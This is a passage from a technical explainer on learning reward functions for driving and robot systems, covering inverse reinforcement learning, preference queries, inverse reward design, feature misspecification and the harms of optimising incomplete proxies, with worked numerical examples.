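- Right lane nice: stay in the right lane but leave the road to avoid cars.
- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right but return to hit cars in the right lane.
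- Middle lane: stay in the middle and ignore all other cars.

The algorithm ran for 30 rounds for each style, and the researchers chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. They report that the car reproduced the character of every style. These are their figures for the nice style, where the first two rows are essentially shares of driving time:

| | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
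|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| Car | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |

The car imitates the teacher very well. Its share of time in each lane is within about four percentage points of the teacher's, and it is in a collision for roughly one step in 10,000.

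The weights are much less convincing as a statement of what the teacher values. A collision subtracts 0.0767 per step and the right lane adds 0.0318, so a step of collision cancels about 2.4 steps in the right lane. At ten steps per second, that is about a quarter of a second of driving in the preferred lane, although the teacher's highest priority was to avoid collisions. Abbeel and Ng do not print the weights for the other nine distances, which may also penalize getting near another car, so the total penalty for a collision could be higher. The lane weights are odd too, because the weights for the middle and left lanes differ by only 0.0001 even though the teacher preferred the middle lane.

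The car still avoids collisions, because even a low penalty is enough when they are easy to avoid. The same weights might produce very different driving on a road where avoiding a car meant a long detour through a worse lane.

The nasty driving style gives another reason not to read the weights as preferences. The teacher never left the road on either side, yet the weight is −0.1098 for leaving it on the left and −0.0056 for leaving it on the right. Nothing in the demonstration supports this twentyfold difference. Abbeel and Ng think the weights in their table generally make intuitive sense, but they add that there is no theoretical guarantee about them.

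The test is also limited as evidence of imitation. There was no true reward to score the cars against, and the researchers who judged the likeness had also chosen which policies to show. They used only one demonstration per style. With 15 features, by their formula, they would need about 19,000 to be 95% sure of coming within a tenth of the largest possible return. That figure is for the worst case. In a separate test on a grid with a known reward, a few demonstrations were enough to get close to the expert's performance, far fewer than simple methods of copying the expert's actions needed.

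### Why many weightings fit the same driver

Weights of zero fit any driver, because they make all policies equally good. Even with those ruled out, many different weights can fit the same driver. In the first example, with the other weights fixed, cruising is the best policy whenever the weight on close following is below −0.25, so someone who always cruises could have a weight of −0.3 or −300.

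The crash penalty c is especially hard to infer from demonstrations. Suppose the teacher averages one crash per 100,000 km and still chooses to make 10 km trips. By the earlier break-even formula, this shows only that c is less than the reward for 10,000 completed trips. A lower limit has to come from risks the teacher declined to take, and a recording of ordinary driving may contain few clear examples.

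Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a second ambiguity. Many different policies, or mixtures of policies, can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng offer no rule for choosing among them. Some of these mixtures favour particular routes for no reason that the features can explain. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over trajectories with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, among all those that match the driver's totals. When nothing in the environment depends on chance, that distribution is:

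P(trajectory) = exp(w · f) / Z(w)

Here f is the list of feature totals for the trajectory, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation for environments that involve chance.

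To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the driver's average totals with the totals that the model predicts:

change in w ∝ (driver's totals) − (model's expected totals)

If the driver spends more time in the right lane than the model predicts, the weight on that lane goes up. The weights stop changing when the model's predicted totals match the driver's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

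Under this approach, a driver can occasionally take a poor route without contradicting the model. The approach also gives meaning to the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight leaves the best trajectory unchanged but raises the predicted probability that the driver will choose it.

It doesn't always settle the weights, however. Suppose that a driver can only overtake or cruise, and overtakes on 73% of trips. The two styles differ by (3, −5, 4) in their totals, so the model fits if:

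3w₁ − 5w₂ + 4w₃ = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

This is one equation with three unknowns. Weights of (0.5, 0.1, 0) satisfy it, and so do (1, 0.2, −0.25), but only the second set penalizes tailgating. The weights become unique only when the available drives differ in enough ways.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks and divided it into about 13,000 trips. After discarding some that were too short, circular or noisy, they used a fifth of the rest to learn a single set of weights for all the drivers. The 22 features counted miles on each kind of road and turns of each kind. The researchers then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their starting points and destinations:

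| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route under the same weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The method in the third row assigns probabilities to individual turns rather than whole routes, which can distort its predictions. If three routes are equally good but two share their first road, the driver first chooses between two roads. This method therefore gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third.

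The differences in the table are statistically significant, but the last three rows are close together, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts 72% of the distance. The learned weights also give usable trade-offs between features. Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds of driving and found, for example, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each new stretch of road, which counts against routes made up of many short streets. The experiment tested how well the weights predict routes, but it had no way to check whether they reflect what drivers value.

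### Asking which drive is better

A demonstration shows how someone drives, which may not be how they want to be driven. Some manoeuvres are also hard to demonstrate. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues give the example of aggressive driving and add that people find it difficult even to say how much reward a trajectory should get. The researchers show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. Sadigh's dissertation of the same year, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts this with asking someone to rate the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10.

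The method starts with a probability for every possible weighting and updates it after each answer. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, who used a later version in a similar driving simulation, write the update like this:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

P(person prefers A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two trajectories under the weights w. The second formula allows for careless answers. If the returns are equal, both answers are equally likely, and if A's return is higher by 2, the person chooses A 88% of the time.

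Suppose the designer considers −0.2 and −0.3 equally likely as the weight on close following. The person watches an overtaking drive and a cruising drive, with the feature totals given earlier, and prefers the cruising one. With a weight of −0.2, overtaking scores 0.2 higher, so the formula gives a preference for cruising a probability of 45%. With −0.3, cruising scores 0.2 higher and the probability is 55%. The designer's belief in −0.3 therefore rises from 50% to 55%. It would take 15 such answers in a row to reach 95%.

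Choosing better questions speeds this up. If the two drives differed by 2 points in each direction instead of 0.2, a single answer would raise the belief to 88%. But even a perfectly reliable answer to a two-option question can at best halve the number of equally likely weightings, so finding the right one among 1,000 takes at least ten questions.

Sadigh and colleagues therefore have the algorithm design each question. It constructs two trajectories that the car could physically follow, chosen so that the person's answer is expected to rule out as much of the space of remaining weightings as possible, an amount they call the *volume removed*. In simulated driving, their method approached the desired reward faster than methods that ignored earlier answers when choosing questions or didn't construct their own trajectories. They also proved a limit on how many questions the method needs and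 tested it with people.

According to *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for learning from comparisons, volume removal is an ill-posed objective for choosing questions and has known failure cases. It can fail when the algorithm shows the same trajectory twice, because each answer then has a probability of 50% under all weightings. The update multiplies by that probability, which halves the total volume even though the designer has learned nothing. Katz and colleagues report that researchers later got better results by choosing the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is zero for two identical trajectories.

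Informative questions can still be bizarre. Katz and colleagues show one in which the car either crashes into another vehicle repeatedly or leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer might help separate the weight on collisions from the weight on staying in lane, but it seems to tell us little about ordinary driving. Katz and colleagues preferred to pick two plausible but clearly different weightings and show the best drive under each. Their 15 participants, all licensed drivers, each answered 100 such questions, which is a lot of effort to set the weights of four features. Sadigh also warns in her dissertation that the preferences people express in comparisons may differ from the reward they would follow in practice.

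Comparisons, like demonstrations and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, reveal little about the size of a large crash penalty unless people judge very small risks of a crash. No pair of video clips can show risks that small.

Katz and colleagues point out that Sadigh and colleagues learned similar weights for everyone they asked about driving. The participants may have wanted the same thing, or the features may have been too coarse to show their differences.

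### The designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) gives a driving example in which someone who designs a reward in clear weather may never specify that the car should slow down on a wet road. An ordinary learning algorithm would then treat speed on wet roads as irrelevant.

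The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ are the weights the designer wrote and w* the ones that express what they want, then:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of a system trained on w̃)

The expected return covers only the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. With β = 0, the written weights would be random. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the probability of each possible w*, given the written weights.

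Suppose a designer can give close following a weight of either −0.2 or −0.3, with the other weights as before, and chooses −0.3. The trained car cruises. If the true weight is also −0.3, cruising is worth 3.6 and overtaking 3.4, so with β = 10 the designer had an 88% chance of choosing −0.3. If the true weight is −0.2, overtaking is worth more, and the chance was only 12%. The choice of −0.3 is therefore good evidence against a true weight of −0.2. But a true weight of −50 would also have made −0.3 an almost certain choice, because it is the only option that stops the car overtaking. The inference depends only on the behaviour that the chosen weight produces.

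If the reward also has a feature for driving fast on wet roads, but the training roads are always dry, each training drive has the same value whether that feature's true weight is 0 or −10. The designer's written reward therefore gives no evidence for one weight over the other, and both remain as likely as they were before.

Calculating these probabilities exactly is impractical because it requires solving the training environment for every reward the designer could have written. One shortcut solves it only for the written reward and records the resulting feature totals. It then applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, treating these totals as if they came from β human demonstrations. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the larger β is.

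The system still has to act while it is uncertain about the weights. Planning with the average of the possible weights would hide the risk, so the researchers drew a sample of weightings and chose the route with the best worst-case score across the sample. In the wet-road example, the car would plan as if driving fast carried a 10-point penalty, and slow down.

*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. On the test map, 5% of the cells are lava, which the designer hadn't thought of. In the simplest version, the robot has a feature that identifies lava, but the weight on that feature made no difference in training because the training map had no lava. A robot that took the reward literally would drive across the lava whenever that was shorter, while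 one using inverse reward design usually went around it.

A harder version had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 measurements for each cell, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. Many other weightings of the measurements would have produced the same behaviour in training, and some of them give lava a very low score. Planning for the worst case again kept the robot away from lava. This worked less well when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the reward was calculated.

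The researchers note that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. The worst case also depends on the baseline it is measured against. If staying put always counts as zero, the robot moves only when moving is better under every weighting in the sample, so a car designed this way might never leave its parking space. Of the alternatives the researchers tried, comparing each route with the average totals from training worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

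No human designers took part, and in the simplest version the researchers chose the written rewards at random. Their formula treats a designer's errors as random deviations from a good reward, but the experts' errors in Hungry Thirsty were largely systematic. The researchers plan to study biased designers.

### One road at a time

Designers usually look for a single set of weights that works everywhere, and fixing the car's behaviour on one road can spoil it on another. Ratner and colleagues let them write a separate reward for each environment. They then combine the rewards using the observation model from inverse reward design:

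P(w* | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w̃₁ | w*) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w*) × P(w*)

Suppose a car drives well on a motorway with any weight on close following from −1 to −0.25, and in town with any weight from −0.3 to −0.1. A designer working on both at once has to choose a weight between −0.3 and −0.25. A designer working on each separately could choose −0.8 for the motorway and −0.15 for the town. Neither weight works in both places, but each produces the same driving as a range of other weights, and the combined evidence favours the overlap between the two ranges.

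Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all of them. They recruited people online, 30 to set weights for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to keep away from a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods, adjusting the weights with sliders. On average, designing separate rewards took 51% less time, and participants rated it 85% higher for ease of use. In new environments, it also led to 70% lower *regret*, the true reward lost by following the designed reward instead of the true one.

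Part of this gain could have come from the statistical inference rather than from dividing the work. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. This reduced regret in the grid world, but the separate rewards still did significantly better in both tasks.

Three follow-up studies in grid worlds, with 80 participants each, showed when separate design helps. Averaged over these more varied conditions, its advantage shrank to 26% less time and 44% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-off was easy under either method, and with all five, designing a reward for one environment was as complicated as designing one for all of them together. Separate design saved time with five environments but not significantly with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower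 in every case.

Every participant saw the desired path and only had to find weights that would produce it. This gave the researchers the known right answer they needed, but it did not test whether designers know what behaviour they want. Ratner and colleagues expect the method to help engineers working on self-driving cars, but those engineers would have to specify the desired behaviour themselves and cover far more than nine environments.

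### Learned weights in current driving systems

Inferring weights from people has not replaced writing them by hand. GigaFlow and CaRL, two of the strongest recent systems trained by reinforcement learning, both use hand-written rewards. Researchers who train on benchmark scores often add learned rewards to the fixed rules, according to the 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues.

The two approaches could be combined. A passenger could compare pairs of drives by a policy with adjustable weights, such as GigaFlow's, and the update rule for comparisons could search for the weights that passenger prefers. But a passenger's preferences would be a poor guide to the weight on collisions, because that weight also affects everyone else on the road.

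## What a fixed set of features cannot express

Demonstrations and comparisons can improve only the weights on features that the designer has already chosen. If people care about something that no feature measures, changing the weights will not reward it.

### Fifteen features for a highway

Abbeel and Ng list six things a highway driver trades off, but the 15 features in their driving simulator describe only the car's lane or roadside and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, measured from −7 to +2 car lengths.

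No weights on these features can reward a sensible speed. This does no harm in the simulator, where the car always travels at 25 metres per second. But if a designer let the car choose its speed and kept the same features, driving at 15 metres per second would earn the same reward as driving at 40, as long as the lane and the distance from other cars were the same.

The features also don't record how often the car changes lanes, although "not changing lanes too often" is on Abbeel and Ng's list. Suppose one car spends a minute in the middle lane and then a minute in the right lane, while another switches between them every second for two minutes. If both cars keep the same distances from other cars, their undiscounted feature totals are equal, so any choice of weights gives them the same return. No choice of weights can reward leaving room for a car in the next lane either, because the distance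 features cover only the car's own lane.

A linear reward can still produce behaviour that depends on circumstances. In the "right lane nice" style, the car should stay in the right lane but drive off the road to avoid hitting anyone. No feature combines being off the road with having a car in the way. The learned weights are 0.0929 for the right lane, 0.0081 for the right-hand roadside and −0.1056 for a collision. Leaving aside the unpublished weights on other distances, a step in the right lane earns 0.0929 when the lane is clear and 0.0929 − 0.1056 = −0.0127 in a collision. A step on the roadside earns 0.0081 in either case, so a car that plans ahead stays in the lane when it is clear and leaves it to avoid a crash.

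The features therefore limit what the reward can depend on. For example, the reward for driving on the roadside is still 0.0081 per step even if someone is changing a tyre there. The driver's actions can still depend on some combinations of circumstances.

### Fast on a clear road, slow near pedestrians

Sometimes every relevant measurement is available and a weighted sum still does not fit. Suppose a designer values each step of a drive like this:

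| | Clear road | Pedestrian near |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | −1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 |

Let *fast* and *near* each be 1 or 0, and allow a constant as well:

R = a + b · fast + c · near

Adding the values along each diagonal of the table gives:

Fast on a clear road + slow near a pedestrian = (a + b) + (a + c) = 2a + b + c

Slow on a clear road + fast near a pedestrian = a + (a + b + c) = 2a + b + c

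The two sums are equal for any choice of weights, but they are 1 and −1 in the designer's table, so no weights fit the table. The same arithmetic gave the two coins equal scores, and here it applies to single steps.

No choice of weights can bring the largest error in any cell below 0.5. Call that largest error e. Each diagonal contains two cells, so its sum can be wrong by at most 2e. The intended sums differ by 2, but any choice of weights makes them equal, so 2e + 2e must be at least 2 and e must be at least 0.5. Setting a = 0.5, b = 0 and c = −1 achieves this minimum, with 0.5 in both cells for a clear road and −0.5 in both cells near a pedestrian.

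These are the only weights with a worst-case error of 0.5, and they ignore speed completely. A car trained on them might avoid streets with pedestrians, but it would have no reason to slow down when a pedestrian was near. If the car's speed does not affect how often pedestrians are near, a positive weight on *fast* would make it drive fast everywhere, and a negative weight would make it drive slowly everywhere. The solution is to add a feature that equals 1 only when the car is fast and a pedestrian is near. With a weight of −2 on that feature, 1 on *fast* and 0 on everything else, the reward matches the table exactly.

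The designer may not need a separate feature for speed near pedestrians if their only objection to driving fast there is the risk of hitting someone. A collision penalty covers that risk, and a car that can predict collisions will slow down when the risk is high enough. But if a car rushing past also frightens pedestrians, the collision penalty does not cover that harm.

### What an imperfect fit can cost

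Abbeel and Ng allow for this kind of mismatch by adding a *residual* ε(s), the part of the true reward that the weighted sum misses:

R*(s) = w* · φ(s) + ε(s)

They say that their algorithm's performance then degrades gracefully, and is worse than the teacher's by no more than O(‖ε‖∞). Here ‖ε‖∞ is the largest size of the residual in any state, which is 0.5 in the pedestrian example, and the O means that the loss is at most some constant multiple of it. Their paper gives no derivation, but the constant is easy to find.

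Write e for the largest residual. The true value of a policy π is:

V*(π) = w* · μ(π) + E[ ε(s₀) + γε(s₁) + γ²ε(s₂) + … ]

Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), the second part lies between −e / (1 − γ) and e / (1 − γ). If the car matches the teacher's feature totals exactly, the first part is the same for both. They can therefore differ only in the second part:

V*(teacher) − V*(car) ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

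An inexact match adds its own error to this. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.5, the bound is 2 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 100. Rewards between −1 and 1 give discounted totals between −100 and 100, so the car could lose half of that range and still be within the bound.

This full loss can occur in the pedestrian example. Suppose a pedestrian is near on a random half of all steps. The teacher drives fast when the road is clear and slowly otherwise, which earns 0.5 per step on average, or 50 in total. Another car does the opposite and averages −0.5 per step, or −50 in total. Both cars are fast half the time and near a pedestrian half the time, so their feature totals are identical. An algorithm that only matches these totals could accept the second car as a perfect imitation of the teacher.

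The maximum-entropy method would avoid this extreme because it spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow. It would predict that the driver goes fast half the time, whether or not a pedestrian is nearby. A car that drove this way would average 0, which is 50 less than the teacher.

"Graceful" is still fair in one respect. Dividing the bound by the full range, 2 / (1 − γ), leaves e, the largest residual, whatever the discount factor. Halving e therefore halves the share of the range that the car could lose. But when e reaches 1, the bound allows any loss, and even a reward of zero everywhere has a largest residual of no more than 1.

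Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every pair of state and action would remove the residual entirely. Their test grid has 128 × 128 cells and four actions, so this would take 65,536 features instead of the 64 they used. The worst-case formula that gave 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features gives about 194 million for 65,536. The algorithm usually needs far fewer, but extra features make learning slower. In the grid experiments, it needed fewer demonstrations when the regions that carried any reward were specified in advance.

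### Matching only what the learner can see

The residual describes the worst error in any single state. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) measure how much of the true reward depends on features that the learner cannot see. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features known to the teacher, and scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1. The learner sees only some of these features, or only certain combinations of them.

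The *teaching risk* ρ is the length of the part of the weight vector that is invisible to the learner. When the learner simply lacks some features, this is:

ρ = √(sum of the squared weights on the missing features)

The teaching risk is 0 if the features the learner is missing do not matter and 1 if only those features matter. In the first example, the weights for speed, middle lane and close following were 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, which become 0.91, 0.18 and −0.37 after scaling to unit length. The teaching risk is therefore 0.37 for a learner that cannot detect close following and 0.91 for one that cannot measure speed.

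If the learner matches the teacher on every feature it can see, the gap between their true values is at most:

ρ × (distance between their full lists of feature totals)

Suppose the teacher cruises, with totals of 6 for speed, 9 for the middle lane and 1 for close following. A car without the last feature could match the 6 and the 9 but have a total of 5 for close following. The distance is 4, so the gap in value can be up to 0.37 × 4, or about 1.5. It reaches that limit here because the two drivers differ only in the missing feature. The car's value is about a fifth lower than the teacher's, even though the car appears to imitate the teacher perfectly.

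Haug and colleagues give a small example with a much worse result. Five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy moves right as fast as it can and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner's only feature shows whether it is in the central cell. Moving left and alternating between the first two cells gives the same total for that feature, because each starting position has a mirror image. The learner could therefore match the teacher exactly on this feature and still average −0.75 per step, while the teacher averages 0.75.

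A teacher who knows that the learner is missing features can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. If the teacher goes to the central cell and alternates between it and the cell to its right, the average is only 0.25 per step, but the worst match is now the mirror image of that policy, which averages −0.25. Both comparisons leave out policies that involve chance.

Haug and colleagues also prove that when the teaching risk is above zero, the policy that is best under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. But with finitely many states and actions, this set has corners, and a policy at a corner can be best under a range of weights. For example, if only overtaking and cruising are available, a learner whose only features are speed and the middle lane can still rank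 cruising first by giving the middle lane more than 0.6 times the weight of speed.

Haug and colleagues used grids with 100 features to test how much teaching risk matters. They gave each learner between 1 and 100 random combinations of these features and trained it with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The learners' performance varied less as the risk fell. But many learners did well even at fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative in general. High risk did less harm when future rewards were discounted only a little, since a learner that could detect only one distant reward had time to reach it.

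Calculating the teaching risk requires the true weights, so a designer who doesn't know them can't use it to check a reward. The teaching risk also doesn't depend on whether the missing feature can vary independently of the others. If a car that follows closely always loses points on some other feature, leaving out close following may do no harm.

### When a reward leaves something out

A missing feature is more dangerous if the system can gain by making it worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions any such omission eventually does more harm than the system does good. Their argument has these premises:

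- A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so getting more of one eventually means having less of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- The system's objective, or proxy, covers only some of the attributes and always increases with each of those.
- The system keeps improving the proxy until it reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, the highest possible score.

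They prove in their first theorem that if such a system settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards, and get a higher score.

This may not matter much if the omitted attribute's minimum is acceptable. The paper's second theorem needs two more premises. The first is that, for any level of welfare, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either physically impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can cause this. The second is that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. For any level of welfare, however low, one of the states at or above that level has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can raise the score further by lowering the omitted attribute and raising a rewarded one. The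 highest scores therefore lie below that level of welfare, and a system that keeps improving the proxy will end up there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18. The system maximises only revenue plus engagement quality. Welfare rises at first, and can reach 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1 as revenue and engagement quality approach 7.07 each and the other two approach zero.

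The example shows a limited loss because it doesn't meet the theorem's premise about competing attributes. In the theorem, lowering an omitted attribute always frees some resources. The example uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead.

The premise that people leave things out is the easiest to accept. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing rewards to writing contracts. Economists assume that nobody can list every contingency in a contract, and the paper argues that specifying a reward perfectly is routinely impossible too. The driving rewards that leave out comfort and running costs are consistent with this.

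The other premises are less certain to hold for driving. Attributes do not always compete. The maintainers of highway-env left out following distance because they expected a car that avoids collisions to keep its distance anyway. If they are right, improving the rewarded attribute also improves the omitted one.

A proxy also doesn't have to keep increasing. If a speed feature is capped at 10 metres per second, the car gains no reward by sacrificing comfort to go faster than that. Some features are also tolerable at their minimum. Comfort is one, because tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake and therefore how much discomfort it can cause. The worst possible harm to people outside the car is far greater.

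Training may also stop well before the proxy reaches its maximum. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, four of nine faulty rewards did not lower the true reward, though not all of the faults were omissions. Because the theorem does not establish how soon the damage begins, it is better evidence about what stronger optimisation could eventually do than about how any particular car will behave.

When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax some of their premises, they find that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain if the system holds every omitted attribute constant. But this requires the system to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which they consider difficult.

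Another option is to revise the proxy regularly. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before anyone reacts. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. But if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough, a person can keep improving the outcome by rewarding whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement quality. Once all four attributes equal 5, they add equal value and the person should stop the system.

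### Features that stand in for other features

A learned reward may seem to include something that it has no feature for, because another feature happens to go with it. Suppose a teacher likes driving in the right lane, which is worth 0.1 per step, but dislikes being close to a cyclist, which is worth −0.5. The learner has features for lanes but not for cyclists. On the training roads, cyclists are nearby on 60% of the steps in the right lane and are never near the other lanes. A step in the right lane is therefore worth, on average:

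0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.2

A learner that fits these averages gives the right lane a weight of −0.2 and the left lane a weight of 0. This works well on the training roads, because the car stays away from cyclists. On a motorway without cyclists, the car avoids the lane the teacher prefers. On a street where the cyclists ride on the left, the left lane is worth −0.3 per step and the right lane 0.1, but the car still prefers the left and drives among the cyclists.

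Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. The weight on the visible feature absorbs the effect of the missing one, in proportion to how strongly the two are correlated. Tests on roads like those used in training will not reveal the error. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports results of this kind on three benchmark tasks, where rewards learned from large numbers of comparisons predicted new judgements accurately but led to poor behaviour when a system optimised them. Optimisation can break a correlation because it searches for whatever scores highest on the visible features, including situations that no teacher demonstrated.

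Adding the right feature does not help if the training data never separate it from its stand-in. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the player has to collect a coin that is always on the right. Trained systems can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The designer would have to put the coin elsewhere in some training levels to show the difference.

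A hidden cause can also mislead a learner that has the correct reward feature. In a driving example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward depends only on the gap to the car in front. The learner can see the gap but not how hard the car in front is braking, which affects both the gap and what the driver does. Drivers brake when the car in front brakes, so braking may coincide with short gaps in the recordings, even though it makes the gap longer than it would otherwise be. Inverse reinforcement learning can then fail to match the driver's performance.

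### Noticing that the features don't fit

A learner could at least recognise that none of its weightings explains what a person does. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a method for this and tested it on a robot arm. It adds a factor β to the maximum-entropy model of how people choose trajectories:

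P(trajectory | w, β) ∝ exp(β × return under w)

Most methods fix β in advance. A high value means the person nearly always chooses the best trajectory, and zero means they choose at random. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β together with the weights. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 so that values of β are comparable. If β is low for every weighting, the person's behaviour looks random no matter what the robot assumes they want, and the features are probably inadequate.

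Suppose a car has features for speed and lane position, and considers only weightings that reward both. A driver slows down and moves off-centre to give a lorry in the next lane more room. Under every weighting, this scores lower than carrying on. If the difference is 1 point, the formula gives the driver's choice a probability of 27% with β = 1 and almost 50% with β = 0.01. The lowest β therefore explains the choice best. The car can stop and ask what the driver wants, or ignore the demonstration and keep its old weights.

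In one experiment, 12 people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led to the correct weighting with a high β. They also asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for this, and β was correctly low under every weighting.

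The method failed for some demonstrations when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took paths that came close to the laptop, so the robot's confidence was lower when it considered all 12 demonstrations together. Varied demonstrations can therefore reveal that a feature is only correlated with what people care about, when a single demonstration would not.

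A low β can also be a false alarm. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot measured by summing the cup's distance from the table along the path. The best path under this feature drops the cup to table height at once and then moves it sideways. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like careless behaviour. The robot could not clearly identify the right weighting from one such demonstration, but it could from all 12.

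Corrections give the robot less information, because a person may only push the arm briefly. The robot therefore compares the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant. Suppose that k / 2λ is 1 and that a push with a strength of 1 would have been enough. If the person pushes with a strength of 3, β is 1 / (9 − 1) = 0.125. If they push with a strength of 1.1, β is 1 / (1.21 − 1), or about 4.8. Someone who twists the arm to turn a cup upright may also lower it slightly. A robot whose only feature is height measures a lot of effort for a small change, which suggests that the person wanted something else, so it changes its weights very little.

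In a user study, 12 people corrected the robot when it carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Each person did this with and without the new method. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its movements ended up significantly closer to the desired ones with the new method, and people reported less unwanted learning. When the robot had the feature, it performed about equally well with and without the new method.

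The robot avoided drawing the wrong lesson about height, but it did not learn to hold the cup upright. The experiments covered only a few features and one kind of task, and the method for corrections needed examples labelled in advance as explained or unexplained. Bobu and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish inadequate features from a formula that poorly models how people act. They add that a richer set of features makes a misfit harder to detect, since some weighting will probably explain any single demonstration.

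A related method estimates how much information is missing from existing records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A for low blood pressure and treatment B for high. If the records leave out blood pressure, and it is low in a quarter of patients, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may produce a reward that favors B, making the doctors appear wrong 25% of the time.

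Benac and colleagues assume instead that the doctors made good decisions. Their algorithm fits one reward to all the records, freezes it, and then finds the smallest adjustments for individual patients that make the decisions it doesn't explain look nearly optimal. They report that in their experiments the size of these adjustments reflected how much information was missing, and that leaving out unimportant features had little effect. If the doctors did make mistakes, though, the algorithm would treat those as missing information too. A large adjustment suggests that the records lack something the doctors could see, but it does not recover the missing measurement.

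## Adding features or learning them

A robot that detects that its features don't fit, like the arm in the cup experiments, still needs better ones. A designer can let an algorithm combine the existing features, ask a person to teach the missing one, or generate many candidates and keep the useful ones. The designer can also drop the feature list and let a neural network learn the reward from raw measurements. More recently, researchers have used language and vision models to supply features.

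### Combining simple features

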